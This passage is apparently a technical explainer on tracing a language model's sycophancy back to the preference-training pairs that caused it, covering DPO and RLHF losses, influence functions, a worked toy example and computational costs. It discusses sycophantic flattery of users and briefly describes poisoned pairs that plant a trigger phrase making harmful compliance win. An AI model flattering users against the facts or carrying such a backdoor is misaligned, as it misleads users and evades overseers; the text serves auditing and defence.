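# Tracing a Misbehavior Back to the Preference Examples That Caused It

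## Preference training, and what it means for an example to cause a behavior

Data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a given behavior of a trained model. Here, the examples are preference pairs, which developers use to tune language models toward better answers. Each pair contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking one response as chosen and the other as rejected. When a tuned model misbehaves, an investigator can use data attribution to look for the pairs responsible.

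Sycophancy is a common misbehavior in which a model affirms what a user believes even when the facts contradict it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, more than doubled during preference training and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. Preference training used 260,000 preference pairs. Ai2 publishes the chosen and rejected responses, so outsiders can search them for the pairs that caused the increase.

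### How preference pairs shape a model

Pretraining produces a model that continues text, so it may continue a question instead of answering it. Developers therefore begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Preference training usually comes next. Lambert (2025) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preference training works on whole responses, teaching the model which of two is better and what to avoid. Much of the resulting change is in the style of the model's responses.

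The label can come from a person, another model, or a fixed rule. Human labelers compared outputs for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Today another model often does the comparing. In one recipe from the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled four responses to each prompt, had a judge model score them, and took the best as chosen and the worst as rejected. They kept a helpfulness pair only if the best response scored above 6 out of 10 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. For nearly half of OLMo 3's pairs, the developers used no judge and labeled the response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, as chosen and the response from a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, as rejected.

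The older route from pairs to a tuned model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with a reward model, which is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score for a response. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons in which the probability that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

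$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $D$ the dataset of preference pairs. The function $r_\phi$ is the reward model with parameters $\phi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ turns a score difference into a probability. If the two responses score the same, the probability is one half and the loss for that pair is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

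Reinforcement learning then adjusts the policy, the language model that produces the answers. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

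where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the policy as it stood after SFT. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from that starting point: $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two probability distributions are, and $\beta$ sets how much the distance costs. Without the penalty the policy could wander into kinds of text on which the reward model's scores mean little.

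The optimal policy for this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Small differences in reward can therefore have a large effect. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one response scores 0.5 higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of about 150. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this form to show how a preference for agreement in the labels can become a stronger tendency in the policy. They also used public reward models to score agreeing and correcting responses to prompts containing a user's mistake. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts.

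Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around, so that the reward appears as a function of the policy, and put that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. The awkward rescaling factor is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can compute from the pairs and two language models:

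$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The symbols are the same as before. Each fraction compares how likely a response is now with how likely it was at the start, and the loss falls when the chosen response has gained more than the rejected one. Each training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the strongest push on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. An investigator therefore has to read both responses in a pair, because a model can learn to agree with users from a chosen response that flatters or from a rejected response that happens to contain a correction.

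It is worth checking which training stage introduced the behavior before suspecting the preference pairs. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested four small models before SFT, after SFT, and after preference training. The models' agreement with stereotyped statements rose from under 40 percent to over 80 percent, mostly during SFT, but leakage of private information grew mainly during preference training. The SFT data consisted of the chosen responses from the preference dataset, so a single record could do damage as a text to imitate, regardless of the comparison it contains.

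### Cause as a counterfactual

Attribution research defines cause counterfactually: a preference pair caused a behavior to the extent that the behavior would differ if the model had been trained without that pair, or with its label reversed. Suppose an investigator finds a pair whose chosen response praises a user's plainly false theory. Its content makes the pair a plausible cause but doesn't show that it was one, because the model might have turned out the same without it.

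To make this exact, the investigator chooses a query, which is a measurement of the behavior to explain. It could be the probability that the model endorses a set of false claims. Write $f(\hat\theta_D)$ for the value of the query on the model trained on the full dataset $D$, and let $S$ be one pair or a group of them. The effect of removing $S$ is

$$\Delta_{\text{remove}}(S) = f(\hat\theta_{D\setminus S}) - f(\hat\theta_D)$$

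where $\hat\theta_{D\setminus S}$ stands for the parameters after training on everything except $S$. For relabeling, the first term becomes the query's value after training on the dataset with the labels in $S$ reversed. Everything else, including the starting model and the training settings, has to stay fixed. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticizes earlier work on selecting pairs for treating quality as a property of the data alone, when the usefulness of a pair also depends on the model and how developers train it. The same goes for blame. A pair that taught one model to flatter may do nothing to another.

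Removing a pair takes away the prompt, both responses and the judgment, while relabeling keeps the text and reverses the judgment. If the trained model gives probability $p$ to the recorded preference, the pair pushes the score difference toward that preference with a force proportional to $1-p$. Removal takes away that push. Relabeling also adds a push of size $p$ in the opposite direction, for a total change of 1. For a pair the model has learned well, with $p = 0.9$, the initial effect of relabeling is therefore ten times that of removal. For a pair the model still ranks the other way, with $p = 0.2$, the effects are close, at 1 for relabeling and 0.8 for removal. This calculation covers only the initial push, which full retraining can magnify or undo.

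Relabeling a preference pair is a sensible repair when its label is wrong, but if the label is right and something else causes the problem, relabeling teaches the model to prefer the worse answer. For example, reversing the OLMo 3 pairs that compare a large model's response with a very small model's might well reduce agreement, but it would also train the policy to write like the small model.

### Why testing one pair at a time falls short

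The ideal test of this definition is to remove one pair, train again, measure the query, and repeat for every pair. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, call this leave-one-out retraining the "conceptual gold standard", but note that it takes too much computation to be practical. OLMo 3 would need 260,000 training runs, which would take almost thirty years in sequence even at an hour each. Removing one pair is also likely to change the model less than changing the random seed does, so each run would need repeating. In practice, researchers estimate the effects with scores that take less computation, such as influence functions, which approximate the result of giving an example slightly more or less weight. They then remove or relabel the pairs with the highest scores and train again. This retraining test checks one group of suspect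 pairs at a time.

Unlimited computing power would not solve the problem either, because the effects of single pairs do not add up to the effect of the group. Suppose two nearly identical pairs are each enough to teach the model to praise bad poems. If only one is removed, the other still teaches the behavior, so each looks harmless in a leave-one-out test, even though removing both would end the behavior. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) describes the same possibility for clusters of examples, where removing one member changes little but removing all of them changes a lot.

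Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved a version of this for linear regression, where exact formulas exist. If the data contain $c$ identical copies of an example, then

$$\frac{\text{effect of removing all } c \text{ copies}}{\text{effect of removing one copy}} = \frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-c\,h} > c$$

where $h$ is the leverage of the example, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the fit at that point depends on the point's own label. With two copies and a leverage of 0.4, removing both has six times the effect of removing one. As $h$ approaches $1/c$ the ratio grows without limit. Hu and colleagues call this amplification. They also found the opposite, cancellation, where removing two examples does less than removing one of them, even though each has a positive effect by itself. So an investigator who takes the top hundred pairs from a perfect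 leave-one-out ranking may still not have the hundred that matter most together. A language model is not a linear regression, and the exact ratio does not carry over, but there is no reason to expect a far more complicated model to be additive when the simple one is not.

### Four kinds of culprit

How much a ranking of single pairs can achieve depends on what went wrong with the data. The easiest case is deliberate poisoning, where someone inserts pairs that teach a hidden rule, for instance that a response complying with a harmful request wins whenever the prompt contains a certain phrase. Because the poisoned pairs are few and similar, and hardly anything else in the data teaches the rule, a good ranking can put them near the top if the query includes the phrase. An investigator who does not know the phrase may never run such a query. Goodfire, an interpretability company, notes that existing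 attribution benchmarks rely on deliberately poisoned datasets, so success on them is weak evidence that a method can trace messier causes.

Labeling mistakes are far more common. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in 20 to 30 percent of pairs in popular datasets, a reward model scores the rejected response at least as high as the chosen one. The reward model's disagreement does not prove that the label is wrong, but people who check such pairs do find errors. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked human annotators to look at 100 pairs that their method had flagged in a widely used Anthropic dataset, and the annotators judged 47 mislabeled. A ranking can find mistakes because each one conflicts with the correct pairs around it. But these mistakes may not explain the misbehavior, because independent errors push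 the model in different directions and largely average out. An investigator could find and correct thousands of real mistakes without making the model any less sycophantic.

A systematic labeler bias does not average out as more labels are collected. Min and colleagues study two such biases: a preference for longer responses regardless of quality, and a preference for responses that agree with or flatter the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains that an influence that consistently pushes judgments in the same direction remains after aggregation, even when labelers work independently. The paper's own example, the effect of stress on labelers, is still a hypothesis, but the statistical point holds for any persistent bias.

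There is real but modest evidence that labelers favor agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzed Anthropic's data and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features of a preferred response, though its preference model also favored truthful responses. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how agreeable the responses were in three datasets. In Anthropic's, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5 percent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from real users, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries.

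A ranking can bring up the strongest instances of such a bias, but it has no natural cutoff because the bias slightly affects a great many pairs. One way to narrow the search is to look only at pairs that compare an agreeing response with a correcting one, since in Shapira and colleagues' analysis only those pairs can create a reward gap between agreement and correction. It may also make more sense to score labelers than pairs. Koh and colleagues did this for the crowdworkers behind a language-inference dataset and found no correlation between a worker's influence and the number of examples the worker contributed. Scoring labelers requires records of who labeled what, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that preference datasets do not reliably include them.

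The hardest cause to trace is an unintended correlation spread across a dataset in which every label may be correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate, as with accurate factual claims. If users in the prompts are mostly right, agreeing responses should usually be preferred, but the model may still learn to favor agreement in general. This explanation fits the OLMo 3 case at least as well as labeler bias does. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that training only on the pairs that no judge had compared produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on the pairs that a GPT judge had compared.

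Sometimes the data contain almost nothing about the subject of the behavior. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) examines how preference training changes the brands that models recommend. A search for recommendation requests in OLMo 3's 260,000 pairs found only three chosen responses and one rejected response that named the brand in question first. The same training stage also increased how often the 7-billion-parameter model picked pesto as a sauce, from 27 to 67 percent of answers. The search does not rule out indirect associations elsewhere in the data, which someone reading the examples would miss.

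Attribution methods rank examples, so they will produce a top hundred even if the cause is diffuse, meaning spread over so many pairs that no small subset is responsible. In that case, the top hundred may account for very little of the behavior. Rosser and Lee found something similar with SFT data, where removing flagged examples often barely changed broad behaviors. A more promising candidate for a diffuse cause is a property that many pairs share, which can be tested by removing or rebalancing all the pairs that have it and training again.

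## How an influence function scores a preference pair

An influence function calculates how a tiny change in a pair's weight would affect the query, then extrapolates linearly to estimate the effect of removing the pair entirely. It therefore needs only the model that developers have already trained. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s to study how single data points affect a fitted model. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to modern machine learning, and later work on preference pairs starts from that paper's formula.

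### The derivation

Let $\ell_i(\theta)$ be the loss on pair $i$, and suppose that training minimizes the total

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \ell_i(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where the last term is a penalty on large parameters. The gradient of a loss, written $\nabla\ell$, is a list with one number per parameter, giving how quickly the loss rises as that parameter increases. At the trained parameters $\hat\theta$ the total loss is at its lowest, so its gradient is zero. The individual pairs still push in different directions there, but the pushes cancel.

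The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the total loss. It gives the curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. A push moves the parameters only a little in directions of high curvature, where the loss climbs steeply on both sides of the minimum, and much further in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

Now give one pair $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$. The new optimum $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ minimizes $L(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell_z(\theta)$, so the gradient of that sum must be zero there:

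$$\nabla L(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_z(\hat\theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Differentiate this with respect to $\varepsilon$ and then set $\varepsilon$ to zero. The movement of the optimum contributes the Hessian times the movement, and the extra weight contributes the pair's own gradient:

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla\ell_z(\hat\theta) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_z(\hat\theta)$$

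This says how the parameters move. The effect on the query $f$ follows from multiplying by the query's gradient, entry by entry, and adding up the results:

$$s_f(z) = -\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_z(\hat\theta)$$

$s_f(z)$ is the pair's influence score. Removing the pair lowers its weight by 1, so the predicted change in the query is $-s_f(z)$. Koh and Liang average the loss over $n$ examples instead of summing it, so removing an example lowers its weight by $1/n$.

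With this sign convention, a positive score means that giving the pair more weight would raise the query and removing the pair would lower it. If the query measures a misbehavior, the pairs with the highest positive scores are the suspected causes. Min and colleagues use the same sign. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) does too, and its query is the loss on a validation set, so positive scores mark harmful pairs. Other work, including *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026), leaves out the minus sign, so the same harmful pairs get negative scores. Mixing up the two conventions would lead an investigator to delete the most useful pairs in the dataset.

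### The gradient of a preference pair

The formula accepts any smooth loss, and the Bradley-Terry loss suits it well. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as "logistic regression on reward differences", and Koh and Liang had already worked out the logistic case. Write $m$ for the reward margin, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its gradient is

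$$\nabla\ell = -\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla m$$

The vector $\nabla m$ points in the direction that would widen the margin. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the probability that the model still gives to the opposite preference, so it shrinks toward 0 as the model learns the pair. Substituting the gradient into the score gives

$$s_f(z) = \sigma(-m)\;\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla m$$

This makes well-learned mistakes hard to find. Suppose a labeler wrongly preferred a flattering response, and the model has fitted the pair so closely that its margin is 4. Then $\sigma(-4)$ is 0.018, and the pair's gradient is less than 2 percent as large as it would be if the margin were large and negative. The inverse Hessian can make up some of the difference, because if no other pair constrains the model in the gradient's direction, the curvature there is low, and dividing by it raises the score. But the penalty on large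 parameters keeps the curvature from falling below $\lambda$, so a bad pair that the model has fitted well usually still gets a small score.

Relabeling doesn't have this problem because, as explained earlier, it changes the pair's push by the same amount however confident the model is. Koh and Liang's rule for an altered example, the new gradient minus the old one, gives

$$\sigma(m)\,\nabla m - \big(-\sigma(-m)\,\nabla m\big) = \nabla m$$

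The predicted effect of relabeling on the query is $-\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\nabla m$, which is the predicted effect of removal divided by $\sigma(-m)$. An investigator who suspects that the model has learned some labeling mistakes well can therefore rank pairs by the predicted effect of relabeling, with almost no extra computation. That ranking also gives full weight to correct pairs that the model has learned, so someone still has to read the pairs before changing them.

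In DPO, the margin $m$ is the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The reference model does not change during training, so it has no gradient, and Rafailov and colleagues obtain

$$\nabla\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\Big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\Big]$$

This is the Bradley-Terry gradient with $\nabla m$ equal to $\beta$ times the bracket, so the results on well-learned pairs and relabeling also apply here. The reference model affects only the factor $\sigma(-m)$. At the start of DPO, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of zero and a factor of one half. The bracket is a difference between two responses, so whatever they have in common tends to cancel. A pair in which both responses flatter the user may therefore look bad to a reader but teach the policy little about flattery.

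The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so long responses can have very large gradients. In their study of language-model pretraining, Sindlinger and colleagues scale gradients to unit length to keep outliers from dominating the ranking. For a preference pair, that scaling would also cancel the factor $\sigma(-m)$, which would no longer shrink the score of a mistake the model had learned well. But the score would compare only the directions of the gradients, so it would no longer predict how far the query moves.

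### A worked example

A reward model with one parameter is small enough to check by hand. Let the reward be $w$ times $a$, where $a$ measures how strongly a response agrees with the user. In four honest pairs the chosen response agrees one point less than the rejected one, so the margin is $-w$. In a fifth pair someone has flipped the label, and the chosen response agrees two points more, so the margin is $2w$. With $\lambda = 1$ the total loss is

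$$L(w) = 4\log(1+e^{w}) + \log(1+e^{-2w}) + \frac{w^2}{2}$$

The derivative is $4\sigma(w) - 2\sigma(-2w) + w$, which equals zero at $\hat w = -0.339$. The trained model penalizes agreement, but only mildly. The Hessian is a single number here:

$$H = 4\,\sigma(w)\,\sigma(-w) + 4\,\sigma(2w)\,\sigma(-2w) + 1 = 0.972 + 0.894 + 1 = 2.866$$

The honest pairs contribute 0.972, the flipped pair 0.894 and the penalty 1.

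If the query is $w$, then $\nabla f = 1$. The flipped pair has a margin of $-0.677$ and $\sigma(0.677) = 0.663$, so its gradient is $-0.663 \times 2 = -1.326$. Its score is $1.326/2.866 = 0.463$, so removing it should move $w$ by $-0.463$. An honest pair has a margin of $0.339$ and a gradient of $+0.416$. Its score is $-0.145$, so removing it should move $w$ by $+0.145$. Minimizing the loss again on the changed data gives the actual changes in $w$.

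| Change to the data | Influence estimate | Newton step | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the flipped pair | −0.463 | −0.673 | −0.704 |
| Remove one honest pair | +0.145 | +0.159 | +0.156 |
| Relabel the flipped pair | −0.698 | −0.698 | −0.809 |

The signs are right because this loss is convex, meaning it curves upward everywhere and has a single minimum. Without the flipped pair, the loss slopes upward at $w = -0.339$, so its minimum must lie at a lower $w$.

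The estimate for the flipped pair is too small because the influence function divides the push by the full curvature of 2.866, even though removing the pair also removes 0.894 of that curvature. Dividing by the remaining 1.972 gives $-0.673$. This is the Newton step, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss without the pair. The rest of the gap arises because the honest pairs fit better as $w$ falls, which shrinks their curvature and makes $w$ fall by more than 0.673.

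*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects the estimate for logistic regression by multiplying it by $1/(1-h)$, where $h$ is the leverage of the removed example, which here is its share of the total curvature. The flipped pair has a share of 0.31 and needs a factor of 1.45, while an honest pair has a share of 0.085 and needs a factor of 1.09. The uncorrected influence function is therefore least accurate for the flipped pair, which matters most. Rubinstein and Hopkins found a similar underestimate after adding an automobile image mislabeled as a truck to a training set. They expect the problem to grow when a model has at least as many parameters as examples, and a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on 260,000 pairs has far more. For removing many examples at once, *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) adds another factor,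 the inverse of the fraction of examples kept.

Koh and colleagues proved that, for copies of a single example and a query that is linear in the parameters, the Newton step is at least as large as the influence estimate and at most $1 + \sigma_{\max}/\lambda$ times as large, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the highest curvature due to the data. A stronger penalty narrows this range. For the flipped pair, the Newton step is between $-0.463$ and $-1.326$.

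The influence estimate is 86 percent of the true change for relabeling and 66 percent for removal. In this model, a pair's curvature depends on $\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)$, which is the same for $m$ and $-m$. Reversing the label therefore leaves the curvature at the starting point unchanged, so the Newton step matches the influence estimate.

### How the query decides what the search finds

With one parameter, changing the query can only rescale the scores or reverse all their signs. With many parameters, it can change the order completely. Suppose the toy model can also reward length, and agreeing responses in the data tend to be long. The Hessian might then be

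$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

with the 2s reflecting the overlap between agreement and length. Consider a pair whose responses agree with the user equally, but whose chosen response is one point longer. Its margin is currently zero. If the query is the weight on length, the pair's score is $+0.167$. If the query is the weight on agreement, its score is $-0.083$. More weight on this pair would lower the reward for agreement, because length would account for some of the preferences that the model had explained by agreement. A reader looking for flattery would pass over this pair, and so would a method that compared gradients without the Hessian, since that score would be zero.

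Koh and Liang saw the same effect of the Hessian in a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognize another 7, although many did harm. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias compared influence functions with direct gradient comparison, which leaves out the Hessian, on a reward model trained on about 8,500 pairs of summaries. Removing the pairs that the direct comparison ranked most harmful worked about as well as removing pairs at random. Removing those that the influence function ranked most harmful raised accuracy by at most 1.5 percent over training on all the data, which was not statistically significant. The direct comparison was better at finding the most helpful pairs. Removing its top 30 percent reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance, while removing the influence function's top 30 percent left accuracy at roughly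 56 percent. This was one small dataset, but it suggests that the Hessian matters more for finding harmful pairs than helpful ones.

The query must also be differentiable with respect to the model's parameters. The rate at which the model flatters people does not qualify, because it depends on sampled text. Investigators commonly use the loss on a fixed response instead, such as one that praises a bad poem. But the gradient of that loss reflects everything in the response, including its topic, length and vocabulary, so pairs about poetry may outrank pairs about flattery.

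Sindlinger and colleagues reduce this problem by taking two sentences that differ only in the property of interest, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and subtracting one influence score from the other. The influence function is linear in the query's gradient, so this is the same as scoring the difference between the sentences directly. For sycophancy, the query could be the log-probability of a flattering reply minus that of an honest reply to the same prompt, with length and tone matched as closely as possible.

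Min and colleagues use sets of preference pairs as queries. To find labelers who favor long answers, they build a validation set in which the chosen responses are helpful and short. A training pair with a high positive score makes the reward model worse at preferring such answers. If an expert labels the validation set instead, they can use the scores to find pairs from ordinary labelers that conflict with the expert's judgment.

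A good query can work very well when a few training examples cause the misbehavior. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. They removed 20 of the 24 children from the data, so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. The cause was hard to find from the learned coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. But when the query was the loss on one misclassified child, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. This is close to the best case for the method, because the model was convex and only four records caused the errors.

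An investigator can also search without choosing a behavior, by using each pair's own loss as its query. In the worked example, the influence function predicts that removing the flipped pair would raise its own loss by 0.61, compared with 0.06 for an honest pair. The flipped pair stands out because no other pair supports its label. Koh and Liang used this score to find spam labels they had deliberately flipped. The score is useful for cleaning data but does not connect an odd pair to a particular misbehavior.

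The highest scores can also reflect quirks of the query. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* scored 5,000 pairs against a validation set, without the Hessian, then divided them into thirds and continued DPO on each third separately. Training on the third scored most helpful kept widening the average margin on separate test pairs, but the loss on those pairs eventually rose. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, with the margin growing a lot on a few pairs and shrinking on many others. The middle third gave the steadiest improvement. A query that one investigator builds from a few prompts could have the same problem.

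### Scores for SFT, reward models and DPO

Li and colleagues applied influence functions to each training stage to find which records in Anthropic's preference dataset contributed to the changes they had measured in stereotyping, privacy and other traits. For SFT, they used the average loss per token on the chosen response. The gradient of this loss contains neither the rejected response nor the factor $\sigma(-m)$, so the SFT scores measure only the effect of imitating the chosen response. For DPO, they used the DPO loss. In RLHF, the pairs train a reward model, which is then used to train the policy by reinforcement learning, so they scored the pairs by their effect on the reward model. These scores don't account for the reinforcement learning step.

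The researchers built the query from the model's own responses to benchmark prompts before and after each stage. A high contribution score means that a record pushes the model in the direction it actually changed, which can be an improvement. For example, the models became better at recognizing immoral actions, and an example the researchers had chosen as harmful to ethics received negative scores on that benchmark.

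To summarize a stage, Li and colleagues average the scores after dividing by the largest one:

$$\bar I = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s(z_i)}{\max_j |s(z_j)|}$$

The minus sign makes the result positive when the records lower the loss on the observed change. The averages, computed with a fast approximation to the inverse Hessian, lay between about $-0.02$ and $0.15$. Some match the behavioral measurements. For privacy in Pythia-6.9B, the average rose from 0.040 in SFT to 0.088 for the reward model and 0.124 in DPO, and leakage had also grown mainly after SFT. Li and colleagues hold SFT mainly responsible for the increase in stereotyping, and in Llama-7B SFT had the highest average for stereotyping, at 0.115. In Pythia-2.8B, however, the reward model's average for stereotyping was slightly above that of SFT, 0.108 to 0.099.

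Dividing by the largest score makes these averages hard to compare. If 999 pairs each contribute 1 unit and one pair contributes 10, the average is 0.10. If that one pair contributes 100 instead, the average falls to 0.011, even though the total influence has gone up. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a low average typically means that a few records drive most of the change.

Li and colleagues also picked out records that looked harmful, such as an exchange about whether blonde people are dumb, and found that the scores mostly matched their intuition. An audit would instead have to start from the scores and find records that nobody already suspected. They suggest removing the records with the worst scores, but they report no retraining test, so their results do not show that removing them would make the models more trustworthy.

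### The assumptions behind the formula

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the loss has second derivatives, and that the loss is strictly convex. Strict convexity guarantees a single minimum and a Hessian with an inverse. The toy reward model meets all three conditions, partly because of its penalty. If a reward model has a parameter that adds the same amount to every response's score, changing that parameter leaves all margins unchanged, so the Bradley-Terry loss is flat in that direction and its Hessian has no inverse.

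Li and colleagues defend their use of the method by stating that the losses for all three stages are convex. For the two preference losses, this is true if the margin is the variable, but training adjusts the network's weights. Differentiating the pair's loss twice gives

$$\nabla^2\ell = \sigma(m)\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla m\,\nabla m^\top - \sigma(-m)\,\nabla^2 m$$

The first term never makes the curvature negative. The second term is zero when the reward is linear in the parameters, but in a neural network it can be negative enough to outweigh the first. The second term has the most weight for pairs the model ranks against their labels. If the curvature is negative in some direction, the formula can predict a move the wrong way, so the worked example's guarantee of a correct sign no longer holds.

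The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of the Hessian. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for a small image network that had not converged, and Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used the same value for their reward model. Damping makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates. According to *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), influence functions in neural networks approximate the proximal Bregman response function, which describes how the trained model would change if the example counted less while penalties kept the model's outputs and parameters close to their current values. This is a narrower question than how the model would have turned out if training had never included the pair.

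Preference training also tends to stop before the loss reaches a minimum, so the gradients from the pairs do not quite cancel. Li and colleagues, for example, trained for three passes over the data. Koh and Liang show that near a minimum the leftover gradient adds the same shift to the Newton step for every example, so the ranking of examples can be right even when the predicted sizes of their effects are off. This result does not extend to models further from a minimum. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) describes an alternative, unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of down-weighting an example through every training step. It does not require convergence, but it needs the history of the training run as well as the final model.

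The need for second derivatives is a smaller obstacle. Koh and Liang tested a loss with a sharp corner, and the influence function greatly overestimated the effects of removing training examples. Replacing the corner with a smooth curve when calculating influence largely fixed this.

Finally, the derivation treats the result of training as a single set of parameters, although a neural network's parameters also depend on the random seed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) therefore studies how removing an example changes the distribution of models that training could produce.

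## Running the calculation on large models

In the worked example, each gradient was a single number, and so was the Hessian. In a model with 8 billion parameters, each gradient has 8 billion entries and takes 16 GB at two bytes per entry, so the gradients of 378,000 preference pairs would fill about 6 petabytes. The Hessian has an entry for every combination of two parameters, for a total of $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, or 128 exabytes. A chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations per second would take about 16 million years to invert it by standard methods.

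The score doesn't require the inverse itself, though. Because the Hessian is symmetric, the formula is the same as

$$s_f(z) = -\big(H^{-1}\nabla f\big)^\top \nabla\ell_z$$

and the bracket does not depend on the pair $z$. An investigator can compute the bracket once per query, then take its dot product with each pair's gradient. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) counts this ordering among the main computational advantages over retraining. Koh and Liang estimated the bracket with an iterative algorithm, but each iteration costs at least as much as computing a gradient, and accurate results often take thousands of iterations.

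The investigator doesn't have to store all 6 petabytes at once either, since each pair's gradient can be discarded after taking the dot product. But each new query then requires computing every gradient again. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one such pass costs about as much as one training epoch, which for pretraining is often more than $1 million. Preference datasets are much smaller, so one pass over them is affordable, but repeating it for every query soon becomes expensive.

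### Simplifying the curvature

Most current methods replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the model's outputs as linear in its parameters. For preference pairs, this keeps only the first term of the second-derivative formula given earlier:

$$G = \sum_i \sigma(m_i)\,\sigma(-m_i)\,\nabla m_i\,\nabla m_i^\top$$

With a little damping, $G$ always has an inverse, but it is as large as the Hessian it replaces.

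Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) makes it manageable by treating each layer separately. Within a layer, the gradient from one token is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. K-FAC assumes that these two vary independently, so the layer's curvature splits into two small tables:

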